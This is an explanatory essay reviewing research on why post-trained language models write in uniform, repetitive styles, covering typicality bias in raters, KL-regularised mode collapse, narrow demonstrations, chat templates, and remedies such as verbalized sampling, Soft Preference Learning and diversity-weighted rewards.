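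Suppose the reference model generates four equally funny jokes about coffee, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 53, 30, 13 and 3 per cent. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and they become 79, 19, 2 and less than 0.1 per cent. This resembles lowering the temperature to 0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, except that it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. The bias matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers. It does little harm when one answer is clearly best, because r_true then outweighs it.

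The estimates of α are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it narrows a model. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average likelihood per token, but the formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer, so one cannot put 0.57 directly into it. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness. If base models assign low probability to clumsy sentences, part of α reflects a reasonable preference for better writing.

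### A taste for certain words

Raters may also like particular words, even uncommon ones. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested this as a follow-up to the pair's work on "delve". They first had a small Llama 3.2 base model and Meta's post-trained version of it continue the opening halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The base model used "underscore" 4.3 times per million words, and the post-trained model used it 124.9 times. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4, but the 0.6 reflects only one or two occurrences, so the size of that increase is very uncertain. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of these significantly more often than the abstracts' human authors did.

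The researchers then had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded versions that contained "delve" or other notorious words, in case participants recognised them. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired two versions of similar length, one with the most of the newly common words and one with the fewest. Technology companies often hire raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines and asked them which version of each abstract they preferred. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices, of which 52.4 per cent were for the version with more of the newly common words.

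Juzek and Ward's main test indicates that a difference this large from an even split would be unlikely to arise by chance. But that test treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. Their second analysis allowed for differences between participants and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it comes from comparing the preference with zero, not with 50 per cent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The preference may be real, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than the reported significance suggests.

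The preference also depended on the word. Participants preferred the high-scoring version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. They may associate "nuanced" with chatbots, as others did with "delve", but the researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data.

Even if raters clearly preferred these words, that would not prove that preference training caused the model to use them, because Meta's post-training included demonstrations as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward assume, without testing it, that the demonstrations did not contribute. They also do not know why raters would prefer these words. Young people may favour vocabulary that was already spreading, or raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

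### Length, layout and hedging

Raters can also use length and layout as shortcuts, and reward models can learn to do the same, as happened with length in Stiennon and colleagues' work. Juzek and Ward cite research on features such as bold type and emoji, which found that slight preferences in the training data can greatly change how the trained model behaves.

Preferences like these are especially likely to make writing uniform because they apply to almost any prompt. Whether an answer should mention a particular fact depends on the question, but nearly every answer could be longer or have a heading, a list or bold text. If a reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers with lists, the policy can earn extra reward by including one in a recipe, a letter of condolence or an explanation of inflation. A reward model could learn that a list may help in the recipe but seem out of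 place in the letter, but only if its training data contains enough examples of raters rejecting letters with lists.

Rating instructions can also produce a uniform habit. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that telling raters to reward "epistemic humility" contributed to InstructGPT's hedging, but they did not test this by training a second model under different instructions. If they are right, a developer could reduce the hedging by dropping that instruction. A preference that raters do not know they have would be harder to remove.

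### How the objective magnifies a small preference

Raters don't need to agree strongly for a policy to become uniform. Suppose the reference model uses two phrasings equally often, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first phrasing's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The ideal policy therefore uses the first phrasing more often than the second by a factor of

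(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the factor is 1.5, so the policy uses the first phrasing 60 per cent of the time, as often as raters would choose it. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the policy uses the first phrasing 98 per cent of the time. With β = 0.01, the policy almost never uses the second phrasing.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves this result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With a preference as slight as the 52.4 per cent in Juzek and Ward's experiment, a policy that started with an even split would choose the favoured version 72 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time at β = 0.01. The two versions in that experiment differed in many words, however, so the effect on any single word would be smaller.

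The same arithmetic applies to opinions. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent of people favour a higher minimum wage and 20, 15 and 10 per cent favour three other measures. If the rewards reflect these shares and the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 recommends the minimum wage more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

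They blame the KL penalty, because it does two jobs at once. The KL divergence can be split into two parts:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is high when the policy gives answers that are improbable under the reference model. The entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different answers. Since β multiplies both, lowering it to let the policy improve on the reference model also weakens the incentive to give varied answers.

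*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only resists it. The two accounts differ less than they seem. Without the penalty, a policy that always gave the highest-scoring answer would be optimal. The penalty preserves some variety, but at the usual strengths much less than exists among raters.

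Magnifying the majority's preference is sometimes useful. In the Anthropic preference data that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of this disagreement was probably error. A policy that follows the majority filters out many of the errors that it would repeat if it reproduced every split. But the objective does not distinguish between a split over which of two answers is correct and a split over which of two synonyms sounds better.

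### When several answers are equally good

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, study any reward, including a verifiable one. They compare the ideal probabilities of two answers, A and B:

ln( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = ln( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

If two answers are equally probable under the reference model, a small difference in reward is enough to make one far more probable than the other. With β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10^43 times as probable.

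If the two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and their relative probabilities don't change, whatever the value of β. For example, if one correct proof is fifteen times as probable as another under the reference model, it is still fifteen times as probable under the ideal policy. Both become more common as wrong proofs disappear, but the reference model's bias toward the first proof remains.

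They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up outputting only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the original model already output more often.

The formula explains only part of this result, because it predicts that the policy should keep the original ratio of 1s to 2s, yet some runs ended with only 2s. Chance probably plays a part. While the model is still learning the required format, whichever number it happens to sample more often is reinforced more, and once the other number stops appearing, the model can no longer learn from it. Real training can therefore lose variety that the ideal policy would keep.

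In other conditions, training ends far from the ideal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen chat model on real users' prompts, using a learned reward model. The model gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers per test prompt before this training and 3.96 or 3.88 afterwards, depending on the algorithm, a change well within the margin of error. The answers became somewhat closer in meaning but more varied in wording. The model had already been through post-training, so it may have had little variety left to lose. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the formula as a forecast for any particular training run.

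### Narrow demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow the range of a model's writing before preference training begins. If the examples all come from one or two sources, the model learns the range of writing in those sources.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models were at each stage of training. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between answers changed at each stage. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

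| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Think models learned from answers by only two other models, while the Instruct models' examples came from several sources. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, when it retained 38 per cent of the base model's diversity. A second round of fine-tuning on broader examples raised that to 62 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always reduce diversity, and the range of the examples appears to matter. But some of the recovery may come from retraining a narrow model on anything new.

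How much variety each stage removes depends on the stages before it. DPO removed little from the Think models, probably because they had little left, so the 4 per cent figure does not show how much DPO would remove from a model with its full variety. The two lines ended with almost the same amount of variety, despite their different routes. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that traced the loss to different stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for other creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning for reasoning. Differences in the demonstrations could explain some of this disagreement.

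The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but they also improved less. They met the constraints in about 49 per cent of IFEval's prompts, compared with 79 per cent for the finished Think model. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's and no better, because the reward did not cover stories. Variety also depended on the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded for correct code kept 88 per cent.

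Stories showed the sharpest conflict between variety and quality. The researchers estimated the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts, which would be 1 if all were identical and 16 if all were completely different. The base model scored 6.9, and the finished Think and Instruct models about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. This does not show that the narrower range made the stories better, because a base model may also stray from the request or never finish a story.

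The loss of variety did not show up in measures of wording. Between the base model and the finished Think model, the score for variety in short word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it consisted of different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on one programming test, 57 to 64 per cent on the mathematics tests, and 83 per cent on IFEval. Questions about contested values have no correct answer to converge on, and on one set of these, PRISM, the Think models lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity.

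Olmo 3's recipe is not classic RLHF, so these results don't measure the effect of human feedback. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research on summaries in which classic RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts.

### The chat format

A chatbot receives every message inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. If every demonstration uses the same template, the markers may become a cue for the assistant's usual manner, whatever the user has asked for. Karouzos and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite research showing that chat templates reduce variety. So if a researcher gives a base model a bare prompt and gives its post-trained version the same prompt in a template, the comparison measures the effects of both the template and the training.

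The Olmo 3 study examined another part of the format, the Think models' written reasoning, which might make their answers more alike. When the researchers made these models answer directly, variety did not recover on most tasks, and accuracy often dropped. Stories became slightly more varied but remained far less varied than the base model's. For the most part, training had narrowed the answers the models tended to give, and removing the reasoning did not reverse this.

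### Elias and the lighthouse

One stock story makes it possible to look for the source of a habit in the training data. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five prompts no more specific than "Write a story". At least one of just eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56 per cent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

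The researchers then counted the words in published novels and in Olmo 3's training data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Text | "Elias" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 3,005 |
| Published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's original training data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |

The name "Elias" appeared far more often in the post-training stories than in novels, but far less often than in the models' own stories. Only 3.8 per cent of the post-training stories contained any of the eleven words. The share rose from 3.0 per cent in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8.0 per cent in the DPO data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain why these stories dominate the models' output. They speculate that post-training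 teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the data, which would leave tales about lighthouse keepers as the safest choice.

Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, and a model asked for a story about a cartoon hero has no need to invent Elias. The stock words may be much more common than 3.8 per cent in stories whose prompts don't specify an existing character. The training objective could then account for the rest of the gap. If a reference model wrote a lighthouse story 4 per cent of the time, and the judge preferred it to the alternatives in 60 per cent of comparisons, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 would write one about 71 per cent of the time.

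The study does not show that the judge had any such preference. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories contained "Elias" just as often, the preference data did not reward using the name.

### A reward that spread

A reward can also affect conversations where the developer never meant it to apply. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

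OpenAI traced it to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose instructions asked for playful language. Responses with this setting made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a response with the setting therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as one without it. OpenAI also found that, in 76.2 per cent of the training datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage the personality tended to score answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin higher than answers to the same problem that did not.

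Developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions increased during training with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI infers that the habit carried over to answers given without the instructions. It also describes a loop that could strengthen the habit. The reward makes the metaphors more common in the model's answers, developers reuse some of those answers as demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them, which makes the metaphors more common still.

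OpenAI found many demonstrations for GPT-5.5 that contained goblins and gremlins, and also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It never offered the Nerdy setting with GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the setting. This is consistent with the loop, although OpenAI does not report an experiment that trained the same model with and without the reused answers. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It later removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data.

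The account does not include the source of the Nerdy reward, which could have been human raters, an AI judge or something else, so it is evidence about how a reward's effects spread, not about human taste. The same process could help explain why post-trained models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when Reinhart and colleagues asked them to continue informal speech. If raters mostly reward that style in explanations and reports, it may spread to conversations where nobody asked for it.

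### Which cause matters most

The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models lost most of their variety before they learned from preferences, which suggests that raters' tastes were not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues had the model from each training stage write poems from an opening line. The score for differences in meaning fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO, so about 70 per cent of the loss came before the model had seen any preference data. The pattern is stronger in the Think line of Olmo 3. Typicality bias in the DPO data cannot explain the larger drop before DPO, but preferences may well matter, because DPO still nearly halved the variety that remained in the Tülu poems.

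Comparing training stages cannot fully separate the effect of raters' tastes from the effect of imitating demonstrations. When other models write the demonstrations, as they did for Olmo 3, the new model may pick up the tastes of those models' raters during supervised fine-tuning, before its own preference training begins.

The answers a model repeats are a better clue. Typicality bias predicts that they will be the ones its base model already rated most probable. This fits the preference for the number 7 that West and Potts found, which was already present in the base models. It also fits the joke about a car getting a flat tyre from a fork in the road, which a model gave Zhang and colleagues five times out of five. The bias does not so easily explain repeated mentions of goblins or of a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Nor does it explain "delve", which is much rarer in ordinary text than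 in ChatGPT's abstracts.

A word can be rare in general and still be likely after a particular prompt. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only post-trained models. Counting how often lighthouses appear in stories by the Olmo 3 base model would help show whether post-training created the tendency to write about them or increased it.

The objective can magnify a preference for a rare word as readily as one for a common word, but it does not explain why the preference exists. Reinforcement learning also reduces variety more in some tasks than in others. In the RL-Zero models, variety fell most when the reward was strict, as with code that must pass its tests. Their stories, which were not rewarded, hardly changed.

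Writing can become more uniform without human raters. The Olmo 3 models lost about two-thirds of their base model's variety, although people made few if any of the comparisons in their preference data. To measure how much raters add, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on the same demonstrations, then train one copy on raters' real choices and another on the same pairs with the choices shuffled at random. The second copy would get the same training without learning any consistent taste. None of these studies made that comparison.

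## Whether following prompts must cost natural, varied writing

Post-training taught the Olmo 3 models to follow prompts and removed about two-thirds of their variety. This doesn't show that the first change requires the second, because a different way of training might have taught the models to follow prompts without this loss.

### What counts as a trade-off

Two qualities trade off when no available method improves one without making the other worse. Suppose we score models from three training methods out of 10 for prompt-following and variety. Method A gets 8 and 3, method B gets 5 and 6, and method C gets 4 and 4. Switching from C to B involves no trade-off because it improves both scores, but choosing between A and B does involve one. A new method that got 9 and 7 would remove that trade-off, because it would beat both A and B on both scores.

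A comparison of existing methods can show a trade-off only among those methods. To show that lost variety is a side effect of present practice, researchers need to find one method that improves both prompt-following and variety. Proving that the loss is unavoidable is much harder, because it means ruling out methods that nobody has tried.

### When users want sameness

Following prompts means losing some variety. A base model that sometimes answers a request for a story with a list of writing exercises is more varied than a model that always writes a story, but the exercises don't help a user who wanted a story. Similarly, a model asked for the capital of France should always say Paris. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one programming test, almost all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

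The complaint about synthetic writing concerns prompts that many different answers would satisfy. Zhang and colleagues asked for short stories that begin "Without a goodbye". In all three direct answers they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and a man called Liam finds her side of the bed cold. The prompt did not ask for any of these details. Each story still follows it, and a user who sees only one has little to complain about.

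Variety can also matter when a problem has only one right answer but several possible approaches. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40 per cent use coordinates, but only coordinates work. A model that kept these proportions would have a 99 per cent chance of using coordinates at least once in ten attempts. Under their formula for the ideal policy, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses both approaches equally, only 1.7 per cent of attempts would use coordinates, and the chance of using them at least once in ten attempts would be 16 per cent.

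How similar a model's outputs should be depends on the task and on how many of them someone will see. A person who wants a summary of a report needs only one good summary, while a person who wants ideas for a novel needs several that differ. A magazine that receives stories from a thousand users of the same chatbot needs those stories to differ, even if each user asked only once.

### The study that named the trade-off

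In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. They concluded that RLHF improves generalisation (how well a model handles inputs unlike those in its training data) but reduces diversity, and described this as a trade-off in current methods.

Their main models came from LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta. For summarisation, they fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, trained a reward model on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons, and then used PPO with β = 0.05. For instruction-following, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project. An OpenAI model wrote the demonstrations for those models, but people made the comparisons for the reward model, so both tasks used RLHF in the strict sense. The researchers also tested best-of-16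 sampling from the supervised models.

GPT-4 judged each answer against a reference answer. The RLHF models beat the supervised models on both familiar and new kinds of input. A model that does better on everything will also do better on new inputs, so the researchers also measured how far each model's win rate fell when the inputs changed. When the summarisers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, the win rates of the RLHF and supervised models fell by about the same amount. The same was true when the instruction-following models moved to a moderately different set of instructions, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons with the supervised model grew by about 3.5 points. RLHF's win rate fell much less than the supervised model's only on the hardest set, where each instruction contained several connected steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome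 and discussing its significance.

This evidence relies heavily on GPT-4's judgements. As a check, people judged 25 summaries from each model for each kind of text, with two people judging each summary. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24 per cent of the time and the supervised model's only 8 per cent of the time. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong, but the human judgements don't show an advantage for RLHF on news.

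To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They also compared single summaries of different posts, to see whether a model wrote the same way whatever the input. The table gives results for the largest OPT model they tested, which has 6.7 billion parameters. OPT is another family of base models from Meta. Higher numbers mean more variety.

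| Summaries compared | Measure | Supervised | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of the same post | Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 16 of the same post | Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| One each of many posts | Word sequences | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| One each of many posts | Meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 |

After RLHF, this model wrote almost the same summary each time it saw a given post, though its summaries of different posts varied as much as before. Four smaller OPT models also lost most of their variety on a single post. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, became more repetitive across posts too, and its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63. The main LLaMA model lost much of its variety on single posts and a little across posts. Kirk and colleagues call the loss across posts the first rigorous evidence that RLHF can pull a model towards one kind of text whatever the input. Best-of-16 sampling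 used the same kind of reward model and caused no such loss in LLaMA, so the reward model alone does not explain the loss.

Kirk and colleagues found RLHF's clearest advantage in generalisation on instructions with several steps, but they found its loss of diversity on summaries, where generalisation hardly differed between the methods. Their initial diversity tests on the instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference, though they suspect that their measures, which suit texts of about a sentence, do not work on longer answers. The study therefore shows that RLHF made summaries better, as judged by GPT-4, and less varied, but not that it both improved generalisation and reduced variety on open-ended prompts. The researchers also consider variety less important for summaries.

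They tried to recover variety by strengthening the KL penalty, which should keep a model closer to its more varied starting point. They tested values of β from 0.01 to 1. Higher values generally lowered quality, as expected, but they also lowered the variety of outputs for a single post. The formula for the ideal policy predicts the opposite, so training must not have reached that policy. The researchers leave open whether the trade-off is fundamental. They suspect that it partly is, but that current methods are still worse than they need to be.

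### Counting only the good outputs

A model that produces random characters has varied but useless output. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that are both different and good. Its simplest form is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts.

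Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work, and all 8 do different things. Its score, the number of distinct working programs divided by the number written, is 8/32, or 0.25. A post-trained model writes 32 programs, of which 28 work, but they do only 14 different things. It scores 14/32, or 0.44. The second model repeats itself more but gives its user more distinct working programs to choose from.

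The researchers tested this with 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. The models were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each generated 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. The researchers also collected stories for 100 creative writing prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to rate their quality and similarity.

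The table compares preference-trained models with base and supervised models. Each figure is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a difference of 0.8 is large.

| Preference-trained models compared with | Programs, all outputs | Programs, only valid outputs earn credit | Stories, ignoring quality | Stories, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
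| Base models | −2.29 | +1.29 | −4.58 | +1.53 |
| Supervised models | −1.86 | +0.77 | −2.39 | +1.54 |

Whether preference training reduces or increases diversity therefore depends on whether the measure takes quality into account. The first column compares programs using only embeddings, so a base model can appear the most varied even though very few of its programs run. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, those from the preference-trained models were more repetitive than those from the supervised models. The preference-trained models scored higher on diversity when quality counted because so many more of their programs worked.

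The result for stories is harder to interpret, because a story isn't simply valid or invalid. The researchers multiplied the quality scores of two stories by how much the stories differ. If two stories each score 0.4 for quality and differ by 0.8, the pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.13. If two others each score 0.8 but differ by only 0.4, the pair scores 0.26. The second pair counts as twice as diverse although its stories are much more alike. This measure is reasonable for a user who wants several usable stories. It doesn't address the complaint that all the good stories are the same, and the column that ignores quality suggests that the complaint is right.

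The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, may also have favoured the preference-trained models because it is post-trained too and shares their style. The programming results don't have this weakness, because a program either runs or fails.

These figures mostly concern post-training in general, because only the Llama 2-Chat models in the study were trained with reinforcement learning from human judgements. The supervised models' counterparts came from the Tülu projects, which used DPO and, in Tülu 3, verifiable rewards.

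The findings of Shypula and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues. Preference training makes a model's good outputs both more alike and more common. Having more good outputs can matter more to someone who asks a model for ten ideas, but the similarity matters more to people who read what the model's users publish, because users rarely publish the failures.

### When the default defeats the prompt

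Models sometimes keep their house style even when a prompt calls for a different one, and in those cases following the prompt better would make their writing less synthetic. ChatGPT was notorious for its em dashes, and until November 2025 it kept using them even for users who had explicitly told it to stop. That instruction was clear, and a program could instantly check whether ChatGPT had followed it. Reinhart and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked models to continue informal speech and got dense prose.

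Users can ask a model to drop only the habits they can name. Anyone can ask for no em dashes, but few people would think to ask for half as many nominalisations or know which names to forbid in a story.

A default can also become so strong that instructions no longer override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to take one side on questions of cultural values. Each question describes an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a scale such as collectivism to individualism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Instead of using raters, the researchers labelled the answer at the chosen end as the preferred one.

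They then asked new questions with two kinds of prompt. They used a neutral prompt to measure the model's default. In a steering prompt, they described one end of the scale as a principle, such as giving priority to personal choice, and told the model to follow it when answering. To pass, the model had to give the answer that matched the principle at each end.

Early in the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning moved the models' defaults to the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, the models became worse at following the steering prompt, even on topics left out of training. When steering failed, they chose the trained side whichever side the prompt described. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. Steerability lasted longer when the models answered in their own words instead of picking an option,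 but it eventually declined there too.

The researchers wanted to know whether the models could no longer tell which answer fitted the instruction, or could still tell but gave the other one. They showed the models a description of one side and asked which answer matched it. Accuracy on this task fell at much the same rate as steerability, and when a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually also failed to identify the matching answer. A short round of training on the matching task brought both abilities above 90 per cent in Llama models that had lost nearly all of both, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Since the matching and steering prompts have similar wording, some of the recovery may just be practice on a closely related task.

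Dierking and colleagues trained much more one-sidedly than any commercial developer would, and they studied values rather than style, so their results do not show that ordinary post-training prevents a model from writing plain prose on request. They do show that a strong default is different from a loss of steerability, and that a developer can restore steerability while keeping the default. For writing, that would mean a model with a recognisable style of its own that it drops on request.

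### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The easiest way to get more variety is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers, usually five, and a probability for each. They argue that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke about coffee therefore gets the same joke each time, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities gets a spread that should resemble the range the base model learned from its training text.

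Across poems, stories and jokes, the method's outputs differed in meaning 1.6 to 2.1 times as much, on average, as those produced by asking for one answer at a time. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
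| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities added more for poems and stories.

Verbalized sampling also worked on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state. When asked directly, models kept repeating a few states, including California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, they gave more of the correct answers, and almost none of the additional answers were wrong.

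In creative writing, an AI judge gave models lower quality scores when they used the standard version of the method, although the drop was smaller in larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the answers over several turns of a conversation, raised the scores of larger models instead. Asking for too many answers at once also lowered quality. The method is also less convenient for someone who wanted one story and now has to choose from five.

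Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from the method as smaller ones. The method works only if the model can follow an unusual instruction, so this result is some evidence against the idea that prompt-following and variety conflict. But larger models are also more capable in other ways, so prompt-following may not be the reason they gained more.

Verbalized sampling does not fully undo the effects of training. On the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model, it preserved about 67 per cent of the base model's variety in poems after DPO, compared with 24 per cent for direct prompts. The variety score with verbalized sampling fell from the base model's 45.4 per cent to around 30 per cent during supervised fine-tuning and stayed there through the later stages of training.

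More varied writing isn't necessarily more natural either. With the new method, the stories that begin "Without a goodbye" are about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a song. The plots have nothing in common, but much of the house style remains. The story about the star mentions "the silent symphony of distant suns", and the one about the email mentions "the phantom limb of a friendship". Zhang and colleagues found something similar when models played people being asked to donate to a charity. The simulated donations became more like real ones, but the models' sentences remained harder to read than the real participants'.

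### Raising the temperature of whole answers

Users who can change a model's settings can also raise its temperature. This quickly damages the writing, because the setting applies to every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. If the chance of a nonsensical token rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one in a 100-token text rises from 10 to 63 per cent.

Slocum and colleagues show this with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. In both stories they print from a model trained with DPO, a Dr Amelia looks after her father. At a temperature of 1.4, the relatives change, but one story breaks down into invented words and fragments of computer code.

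Their own method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights in the training objective:

objective = average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

When two answers start out equally probable, α now determines how much the ideal policy magnifies raters' preferences, instead of β. A 60 per cent preference became 98 per cent with β = 0.1, but it becomes 88 per cent with α = 0.2 and stays at 60 per cent with α = 1. The developer can set α to either value without changing β.

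The result resembles ordinary DPO at a higher temperature, applied to whole answers. Suppose DPO would produce one story 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Setting α to twice β takes the square root of both probabilities and rescales them, which gives 75 and 25 per cent. The better story is still more likely, and a gibberish story that had almost no chance still has very little.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's preference data and report that their method gave more variety than DPO with a higher temperature, with a smaller loss of quality. In the example stories, the doctors now have different names, and their patients are a mother and a sister. But one story contains the puzzling phrase "Brenden flickered in her thoughts", and quality fell when α was set high to get more variety. The best results came from a value of α well below the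 one that would reproduce raters' preferences in proportion.

### Rewarding answers for being different

The reward can also include variety. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, called Darling. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and a classifier groups those that say essentially the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. Darling multiplies this score by the usual reward for quality.

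Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The other two jokes differ from all the rest, so they score 1. If a reward model rates the puns 0.9 for quality and the other jokes 0.7, ordinary training makes the puns more likely. Multiplying quality by diversity gives the puns 0.6 and the other jokes 0.7, so training now makes the other jokes more likely. A bad joke still scores low when it is unique, because multiplying by 1 leaves its low quality score unchanged.

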